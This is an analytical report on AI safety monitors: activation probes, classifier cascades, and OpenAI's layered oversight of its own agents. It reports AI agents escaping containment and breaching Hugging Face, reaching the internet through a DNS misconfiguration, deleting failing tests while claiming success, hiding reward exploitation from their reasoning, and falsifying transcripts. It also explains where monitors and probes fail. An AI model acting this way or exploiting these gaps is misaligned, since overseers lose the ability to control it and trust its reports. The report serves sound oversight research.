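Software faults can also let harmful replies through, however high the classifiers' recall. During the 2025 red-teaming, a fault gave participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore recommends testing the system end to end.

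A larger failure was that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated roughly 133 million exchanges there, and the classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero.

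### From weapons to cyberattacks

In 2026, Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity. At first it used them only for monitoring, so a flag did not block the exchange. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 3*, the probes for Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use, covered three categories: activity with almost no legitimate purpose, such as building computer worms; work with some legitimate uses but serious potential for harm, such as developing exploits; and common work that attackers can also use, such as finding vulnerabilities.

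For models on general release, the probes became part of a blocking system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same two-stage design used for CBRN, in which the probe's result also counts towards the final decision. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests on most interfaces, as with Fable 5.

Anthropic's first-stage cyber probe has a broader target than the earlier probe from Cunningham and colleagues. The earlier probe detects attempts to get past the safeguards, and they contrasted it with OpenAI's first-stage filter, which detects a topic. The cyber probe escalates traffic it identifies as related to cybersecurity, so it works more like a topic filter. This should make it less likely to miss an attack that resembles ordinary security work. But the escalation rate then depends on how many customers do such work, and could be much higher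 than 5.5% among software developers.

The classifiers flagged all the harmful examples in Anthropic's main test of coverage. They also flagged requests so consistently in its cyber capability tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Customers therefore get little benefit from the newer model's cyber skills unless they qualify for less restricted access.

Anthropic has reduced the number of legitimate requests it blocks, partly by changing its rules. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need the help. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Some of that reduction may come from the new rule, because newly permitted requests no longer count as detections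 or false alarms.

The classifiers also blocked less of the work that was already permitted. Anthropic took cyber-related sessions from earlier models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as writing secure code or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes this caution to Fable 5.1's greater cyber capability and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

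According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. That result measures the model's own refusals. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but less restrictive safeguards, so its low refusal rate excludes most of the false alarms that Fable 5.1's users encounter.

Anthropic tested the rules on vulnerability discovery using traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out and a language model had then graded. Most traffic has nothing to do with vulnerabilities, so this is an efficient way to find relevant examples. But it probably leaves out requests that the monitoring probes don't recognise as vulnerability discovery. If the screening probe misses the same kinds of requests, the measured block rate on harmful requests will be too high.

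## What goes wrong when probes meet real traffic?

A probe can lose most of its accuracy when live traffic looks different from its training data, even if its target stays the same. In Google DeepMind's tests, a simple probe caught 86% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but fewer than 1% of such requests inside very long prompts. Better ways of combining tokens fixed most of this. Conversations that turn harmful gradually remained hard to detect, and studies on open models found large drops in accuracy on other unfamiliar data.

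### Why cyberattack requests are hard to recognise

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers and defenders ask this model about the same things. A student may ask how intruders got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may paste in code and ask where it is vulnerable. The researchers call harmless prompts that resemble attacks *hard negatives*. Ordinary programming questions also resemble attacks to some extent, and they are far more common than attacks or hard negatives. A probe that had learned only security vocabulary would catch many attacks, but it would also flag defenders' prompts.

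The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns. All the test sets differed from it. For example, the ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding.

The biggest difference was length. To make long prompts, the researchers combined a short request with whole code repositories, up to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes' training data contained no prompts like these, although a programmer asking about a large project could easily send one.

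### Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000

Averaging a linear probe's scores over all tokens fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token a score of 2.6 and each harmless one a score of −3. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is −0.2. If the same 50 tokens appear among 900,000, they raise the average only from −3 to −2.9997. The averages for harmless prompts differ from one another by much more than that, so no threshold could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. To bring the average to zero, each harmful token would need a score of about 54,000.

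Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but gives the probe 900,000 chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 59\%$$

The same probe would wrongly flag only 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens. To match that rate on the long prompts, it could wrongly flag no more than one in 900 million tokens.

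### Attention, maxima and rolling windows

An *attention probe* learns which tokens to count. For each token $t$, it computes a value $v_t$, which is evidence for or against an attack, and an importance $s_t$. It then takes a weighted average:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t e^{s_t}\,v_t}{\sum_t e^{s_t}}$$

This reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, 50 harmful tokens receive 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 5% in a 900,000-token prompt. For the 50 tokens together to receive half the weight in the longer prompt, each would need 18,000 times the weight of a harmless token.

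Kramár and colleagues therefore designed *MultiMax*, which uses the highest value instead of an average. The probe has several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and adds up their highest values:

$$z = \sum_h \max_t v_{h,t}$$

Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but false alarms can still accumulate as the prompt gets longer.

Their third design, a compromise, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, a window with one odd token scoring 2.6 and nine tokens scoring −3 averages −2.44, while a window of ten harmful tokens scoring 2.6 averages 2.6. A 50-token harmful passage contains 41 complete windows, and adding text elsewhere doesn't lower their scores. The design protects less against odd tokens if attention gives one of them most of the weight in its window.

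All three designs are cheap to run on a growing text. It may seem that an attention probe has to recompute its average from the beginning at each new token, but Kramár and colleagues show that a simple update gives the same result:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_j}}$$

This resembles the running average that Anthropic uses, except that the new token's share $\beta_t$ depends on its importance. The system stores only two numbers per head, the average and the total weight so far. For rolling windows, it also stores the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest window average.

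### Results on the long prompts

The test results broadly follow the arithmetic:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The researchers selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. In their results, the attention probe raised almost no false alarms and missed most attacks, although they describe MultiMax as a remedy for attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

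MultiMax's false alarms rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones. Independent errors would have produced a much larger increase, to about 93% if the short prompts had averaged 1,000 tokens. Code repositories contain a lot of similar text, so a probe that handles one file correctly probably handles many others correctly too. But a MultiMax probe with 20 heads instead of ten flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts and only 1.1% of the short ones, so its results on short prompts gave little warning of the problem.

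The selected probe's 3.0% miss rate is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with seven misses in a test set of 231 long attacks, and with so few misses the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Live traffic may contain other kinds of long prompts, such as books, server logs or records of an agent's work.

The linear probe with a running average follows Anthropic's 2025 design. Kramár and colleagues did not test Anthropic's later probe for streamed replies, so the comparison doesn't show which company's current probe is better.

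### The probe against Gemini itself

Kramár and colleagues also prompted Gemini models to classify the same requests as text. The selected probe did better than these classifiers on some kinds of prompt and worse on others:

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
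| Hard negatives, short | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Long | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The probe missed as many short attacks as Flash did but wrongly flagged fewer than half as many short hard negatives. Its training set included harmless security questions that experts had labelled, whereas Flash had only general instructions. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions for the text classifiers, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

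The probe was weakest on attacks that develop over several turns, where it missed about twice as many as Flash. It was trained on only 41 such attacks, so more data might help. On harmless multi-turn conversations, the probe wrongly flagged 7 and Flash 12, but this advantage is uncertain because the test set apparently contained only 61 of them.

Text classifiers can also fail on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55% of the long attacks, so replacing a probe with a small text classifier may not fix this weakness.

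A false positive rate of 0.7% would be far too high for refusing requests directly. In the earlier illustration, it would mean 700,000 false alarms a day and a precision of about 0.13%. The rate on general traffic might be lower, because coding questions resemble cyberattacks more than most requests do. But it would have to be more than ten times lower to match the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flags.

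One of the Gemini researchers writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually the better choice for classification, and lists low cost as the first exception. The results above support this, since the probe's main advantage over Flash is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

### How the error weights choose the winner

No monitor was best on every test set, so Kramár and colleagues rank them by the weighted average they also use to choose thresholds. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary short prompts counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks in one test set. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they want almost no false alarms on ordinary use, but can accept some on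 security questions.

The totals in the paper don't match these weights. They match the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. Recalculating them with the stated weights changes the ranking:

| Monitor | Weighted error in the paper | With the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Rolling windows in training, MultiMax in use | 2.5% | 3.6% |
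| Rolling windows throughout (selected) | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Attention | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| Linear, average of all tokens | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Linear, highest running average | 8.6% | 8.5% |

Flash is best with or without the stated weights. With them, Pro no longer beats the selected probe, and the two linear probes swap ranks. The running average causes many false alarms, while the average of all tokens misses nearly all long attacks, so which is better depends on how much a missed attack matters.

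A weighted average can also hide a near-total failure on one kind of traffic. An appendix gives results for an earlier weighting that penalised missed attacks less. The plain attention probe misses 92% of long attacks, but under that weighting it scores about the same as Pro and better than Flash because it raises almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts.

This may explain why the paper claims in places that its best probes outperform the language models. The selected probe does so under the earlier weighting, but in the main results, both Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe.

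The ranking's weights suit a probe that refuses requests more than one that only escalates them. One version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks and only 2.7% of multi-turn attacks. It ranks second to last because it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, though only 1.9% of ordinary short ones. A developer whose users send few long prompts might still prefer it as the first stage of a cascade, although each long prompt it escalated would be expensive to check.

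### Longer training data or a better design

A developer can also include long prompts in the training data. When Kramár and colleagues did this with the attention probe, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 88% to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. These results were slightly better than those of the selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts. The original attention probe therefore missed long attacks because of its training data rather than its design.

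Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. For a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. A few hundred such prompts don't fit in the memory of the machines that train the probe, so the machines have to keep loading data during training.

A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for one small probe, but the researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Keeping the best version lowered the weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical version. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, so trying more designs was a better use of computation than retraining one.

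They automated part of this search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions. Starting from the attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap to a perfect score. It found the idea behind MultiMax without being given it. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value in the text.

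AlphaEvolve's best probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. The researchers compared it with the selected probe by repeatedly simulating a choice of the best of 100 versions of each. The selected probe did better in 51% of these comparisons, so the two designs are about equally good. AlphaEvolve's final probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long ones to score its candidates, so the probe's result only partly tests how well a design handles lengths it wasn't prepared for.

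The new designs may be unnecessary where live traffic resembles the training data. On a group of public datasets with no such mismatch, the plain attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's designs and slightly better than the rolling-window probes.

### Reconciling the cascade's figures

The cascade of the selected probe and Flash had the lowest error when Flash checked about 8% of prompts. This should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, because the probe costs almost nothing. The paper also reports a lower error than Flash alone at a fiftieth of the cost, which corresponds to Flash checking about 2% of prompts.

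Both figures can be right if they describe different settings. At about 2%, the cascade would already have a slightly lower error than Flash, and checking more prompts would keep reducing the error until about 8%. Alternatively, the prompts that reached Flash may have been shorter than average, and so cheaper to check. Neither possibility explains why the appendix gives about 3% instead of 8%.

The uncertainty in the errors matters more than this discrepancy, since the cascade's lead over Flash could be due to chance. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are also hard to compare, because a probe's interval shows how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions, while Flash's shows how much it could vary with a different set of test prompts. The probe's interval leaves out the variation from test prompts, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

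The cost saving is more certain, because it follows from how few prompts reach Flash. But all the results cover one kind of misuse and only the user's input, so they don't show whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. The monitors also did much worse against people trying to avoid detection. In a test with adaptive attacks, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%.

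### Rebuilding the probes on open models

Outside researchers have since rebuilt some of the Gemini designs. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) inserted personal information into 2,048-token documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect it. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a small neural network that used the average activation across tokens classified 72% correctly. The two probes also read different layers, so the way they combined tokens may not explain the whole difference.

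This supports the argument about dilution, but it is an easy test for a probe that takes the maximum score across tokens. At an error rate of one in a million per token, a 2,048-token document would cause a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. The test documents were also similar to the training documents.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), a group of academic researchers and Anthropic staff, found a weakness in taking the highest score. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, they tested the rolling-window probe and Anthropic's streaming probe on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They argue that such probes rely too much on a few high-scoring tokens, and so react to sensitive biological terms in harmless scientific text. Adding more harmless examples to the training data may not be enough to prevent this, since Anthropic's already contained many.

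Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens instead of relying mainly on the highest. During training, it also penalises uneven scores in harmless text. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised recall by about 36% relative to strong existing probes. The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where another probe sometimes did slightly better. The windows overlap, so the eight highest can all come from one 23-token passage, and a short run of technical terms could still cause a false alarm.

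### When the whole dataset is unfamiliar

Live traffic can differ from training data in more than length. Public safety datasets vary in how their authors write harmful requests and label them. A probe can learn these authors' habits instead of learning to recognise harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. It attributes the loss to superficial patterns in the training examples.

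Training on many datasets reduces the problem considerably but doesn't eliminate it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeatedly trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The best design, an attention probe, had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. This means the chance that a harmless example outranks a harmful one rose from 0.2% to 8.2%.

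The loss is greater when the new data involve a different kind of violation. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained detectors on breaches of professional and regulatory rules, then tested them on ordinary safety datasets. Their average AUROC was 0.552, barely better than guessing. Detectors trained on the safety datasets and tested on the rule breaches averaged 0.476. On financial rules they scored only 0.294, which means they usually ranked permitted text as more suspicious than violations. Lowering the threshold can't correct this, because the detector would flag permitted text first.

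A small change to the input can recover some of the loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and applied the probe there. The model reused its stored results for the conversation, as in Anthropic's self-assessment, so it processed only about 29 extra tokens. The researchers then discarded the added tokens so that they didn't affect the reply.

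They tested this on three open models, again leaving out one dataset at a time. The instruction improved the ranking of attacks in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of up to about 4 AUROC points. It also helped attention and MultiMax probes. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious, so the benefit seems to come mostly from making the model classify the input rather than from telling it what to look for.

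The gain is well short of the 8 to 16 points that Fomin earlier found probes lose on unfamiliar datasets. It is also a gain in ranking, so the developer still needs a suitable threshold. A threshold chosen on familiar data may give a very different false positive rate on new traffic, even if the probe still ranks most attacks above harmless requests.

More training data helps if it resembles what users will send. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes on examples written by language models for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following. The models wrote some examples from the target's definition alone and others from the definition plus a description of the expected traffic. The paper concludes that the number of examples a probe needs depends on how well they cover the traffic, not on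 the difficulty of the target. The Gemini probes might therefore have gained less from a thousand more short attacks than from a few attacks inside code repositories.

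## How do monitors of an agent's own misbehaviour spend their budget?

OpenAI monitors its own agents mainly with language models that review what an agent wrote and did. Probes select which traffic gets this review, but traffic from the company's frontier training runs and internal coding agents goes directly to the reviewing models. People are involved last, but they may have to respond within minutes because an agent can keep causing harm while its case waits.

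### Evidence in many small steps

An agent may overstep its instructions without producing a single message that looks wrong. One of OpenAI's agents, tasked with summarising public data on medical spending in Australia, tried another route when the Medicare website denied it access by the first. Programs often retry after errors, so neither step is suspicious alone. Chetan Arora of Monash University argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that the combination should count as a warning sign. He expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination visible only across several agents, and permitted tools used for unintended purposes.

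The monitor also needs information about what the agent was allowed to do. A rule against explaining nerve gas synthesis applies to every conversation, but deleting a file may be sabotage or part of the job, depending on the agent. Arora points out that many organisations never write down what their agents are allowed to do, which leaves the monitor to compare the agent's conduct with a vague idea of good behaviour.

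Less dramatic misbehaviour is fairly common. Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. To recognise the problem, a monitor has to compare the instruction, the deletion and the final summary, which may be thousands of tokens apart. A base rate of 2% is 2,000 times the rate of one in 100,000 in the earlier misuse example, though agents that break into another company's computers must be far rarer than agents that exaggerate.

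Long sessions increase the computation budget, since the monitor has to process long records, often more than once. Delay matters less to the user, because the agent can usually keep working during a check. What matters instead is the *time to alert*, from the first unauthorised act until a person hears about it:

$$T = t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{investigate}} + t_{\text{page}}$$

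The delay in reporting an agent's misbehaviour consists of the wait until the next check, the check itself, any further investigation, and the time it takes to reach someone. If a monitor checks every 30 minutes and the agent oversteps at a random moment, the wait averages 15 minutes and can last 30. Checking twice as often halves the wait but doubles the number of checks, each of which can raise a false alarm.

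*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for these agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to analyse the agents' reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. Waiting until the end is quick enough for a ten-minute session, but the alert may come two days late if the session lasts two days.

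### Probes and a random 5%

The system that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, each using more computation than the one before. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes for high recall, accepting more false alarms.

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* says the company does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what OpenAI intends in ways it hasn't yet identified. Each case that the probes miss therefore has a one in twenty chance of review.

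The random sample can take up a large part of the reviewing budget. If the probes flag a share $e$ of traffic, the share that layer 1 has to review is

$$e + 0.05\,(1-e)$$

If the probes flag 10% of traffic, layer 1 reviews 14.5% of all traffic, and the random sample makes up almost a third of those reviews. If they flag only 2%, layer 1 reviews 6.9%, and the sample makes up more than two thirds. As the probes get better at clearing harmless traffic, a larger share of the remaining reviews goes to checking for traffic they cleared by mistake.

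### Why some traffic skips the probes

Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic don't pass through layer 0. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous.

The phrase could mean that the probes are too sensitive for this traffic. Coding agents routinely work with permissions, credentials and networks, so probes tuned for high recall might flag most of their traffic. If the probes flagged 70% of Codex traffic, layer 1 would have to review 71.5% of it with the random sample included, and the saving would hardly justify the missed cases. The phrase could also mean that the probes aren't sensitive enough for workloads where a missed case could be very serious. Or the probes may be sensitive to changes in the model, since reinforcement learning keeps altering the weights that produce the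 activations. That would explain the training runs but not Codex.

In all three cases, OpenAI has a language model review all of this traffic, so the probes' misses no longer limit the system's recall. The company evidently considers the extra computation worthwhile for some of its most closely watched workloads. This reflects less favourably on probes than their place in the first layer might suggest.

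### From the reviewer to a person

The layer 1 reviewer is a language model that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, so it can take into account an earlier message that gave permission.

For the frontier training runs and Codex, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This is a sensible time to check because the summary may leave out details that would reveal a problem. An agent can work for a long time before either event occurs, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes on these workloads.

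When the reviewer flags something, layer 2 starts an investigating agent. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from before the last summary, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where someone may have to intervene, and for alignment, where the behaviour deserves study even if it isn't immediately dangerous. The results also help the company assess its models, since *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among its methods.

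Layer 3 covers sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents, and the security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. If a transcript describes a harmless download but the network log shows a connection to an unauthorised server, reviewing the transcript alone could not reveal the mismatch. On workloads without this layer, the security investigator at layer 2 can alert people directly.

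An invented example shows why the sequence is affordable. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and checks each one 20 times, and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.5% of the 2 million checks, producing 10,000 false alarms. If an investigation costs 50 times as much as a check, investigating them all adds only 25% to the reviewer's cost. If the investigators clear 99% of the false alarms, 100 remain, or one every 14 minutes, which would exhaust an on-call team. If a comparison with network logs then clears 95% of those, five a day remain. Each layer can also wrongly clear real cases, which lowers recall.

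High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes if the workload has paging switched on. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically during the investigation. A false alarm in those cases wastes computing time as well as causing an interruption, but the automatic pause lets the company limit damage without waiting for a person.

NDTV Profit also describes a different arrangement, adopted partly for privacy, in which the system doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It applies to selected customers who use OpenAI's most capable models. Where the system supports automatic intervention, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and companies can have alerts sent to their security teams. The customer does much of the reviewing, as with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

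### Flags that don't affect the reward

A monitor on a training run can change the behaviour it is meant to detect. If developers lower an agent's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the agent can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by not mentioning the misconduct in its reasoning. OpenAI says it has observed agents that kept exploiting the reward while hiding this in their reasoning.

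OpenAI runs the monitors asynchronously, alongside training, so training doesn't have to wait for every investigation to finish. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged, so the monitor gives the agent no incentive to conceal anything.

The drawback is that an agent may still receive a high reward for misconduct, and training can then reinforce it unless developers correct the task or scoring that rewarded it. OpenAI has in effect accepted the risk of some bad training examples to keep its evidence reliable. This choice also means that detection helps only if someone acts on it in another way, such as by stopping the run.

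### Monitors that weren't running

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those evaluations, so their recall on this incident was zero, regardless of how well they would have worked on the traffic they covered.

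monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, separate the two questions. They propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test whether monitors cover all internal uses of its agents and, as a distinct claim, whether those monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue. If misbehaviour is equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, the two multiply:

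$$\text{share detected} = \text{coverage} \times \text{recall on covered traffic}$$

In a pilot exercise, the AI safety group METR estimated that monitors could have checked only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October. A monitor with 90% recall on that traffic would catch between 68% and 85% of misbehaviour. At 75% coverage, extending the monitor to all traffic would raise the share caught to 90%, while perfect recall on the traffic already covered would raise it only to 75%.

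A week later, OpenAI described wider coverage for its strongest models. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of those workloads therefore go unmonitored, and METR's range may describe much the same gap.

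Extending coverage is expensive for a system without probes, because a language model has to review every added workload. A cheap first layer could be most useful for this. For evaluations that have no monitor, even a probe with mediocre recall would be an improvement.

### How quickly the alarm came

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with its strengthened monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. Its August report had already claimed that the written-reasoning monitor it was using by then would have paged the team more than a day before the breach.

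Both claims are OpenAI's own reconstructions, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. OpenAI strengthened the system after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar incident. The replay also measures only detection, not false alarms, so a monitor that paged the team every half hour regardless of what the agents did would have achieved the same timing.

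The 30-hour margin also means that coverage mattered more than speed in July. A monitor that took several hours to raise the alarm would still have left time to prevent the breach, as long as someone responded.

The evidence from September is stronger because it comes from a live training run. A model used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment.

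This is a single success that the company chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many other cases the monitors missed. It probably isn't evidence for activation probes either, because frontier training runs skip layer 0. If they already skipped it in September, the reviewer or a later layer must have raised the alarm.

Late detection can also be expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity by its agents. Its search through past records to establish the extent of the breaches reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day.

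### Written reasoning or activations

The strongest argument for using activations on agents is that an agent's own text may be unreliable. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

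Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51-page report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, a research model, so they couldn't rerun it to obtain its activations. Judging by the published accounts, nobody seems to have examined the model's internals during or after the incident.

But the incident isn't evidence that probes would have done better. OpenAI's August claim concerned a monitor of written reasoning, and Henry accepts it as an argument for that kind of monitor. He also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought. Falsified text would weaken a monitor that depends on transcripts, but comparing the transcripts with network logs may expose some falsifications without using activations.

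### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining AI models, has built probes for *reward hacking*, which means obtaining a reward by cheating instead of doing the task, for example by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the probes detect it in real time. Goodfire considers the July incident an unusually stark example because the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

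An outside company can train such probes only on a model whose activations it can access, such as one with open weights. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than its own.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a probe catches 90% of the sessions that involve reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 2% of sessions involve reward hacking, the rate Zhang found for each of two other behaviours, then 1,000 sessions produce on average 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. A text monitor would then check 67 sessions instead of 1,000, but the system would miss at least two of the 20 real cases.

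## Can a monitor flag an internal pattern it was not trained to detect?

A probe can flag a pattern it was not trained to detect if that pattern also raises the probe's score. For example, probes trained on false statements have also detected sabotage by agents. But the probe misses any pattern that leaves its score unchanged, however strong the pattern is. Broader methods can catch some of these patterns, but they either raise many more false alarms or still need someone to decide what to look for.

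### Directions that leave the score unchanged

A linear probe's score depends on only one direction in the space of possible activations. Take an activation with just two numbers, and a probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a constant of −2. If ordinary traffic has activations near (1, 1), its typical sum is 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.6. Three patterns then have very different effects on the score:

| Pattern | Adds to the activation | New sum $z$ | Score | Flagged above 0.9? |
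|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained target | (4, 3) | 4.4 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Untrained, overlapping | (4, 0) | 2.6 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Untrained, perpendicular | (3, −4) | −0.6 | 0.35 | No |

The third pattern moves the activation as far as the trained target does, but its two contributions to the sum cancel out. The probe therefore flags exchanges with this pattern as often as ordinary ones. If the probe's false positive rate is 0.05%, its recall on the pattern is also 0.05%. When the two rates are equal, precision equals the base rate, so a flag is no evidence that the pattern is present.

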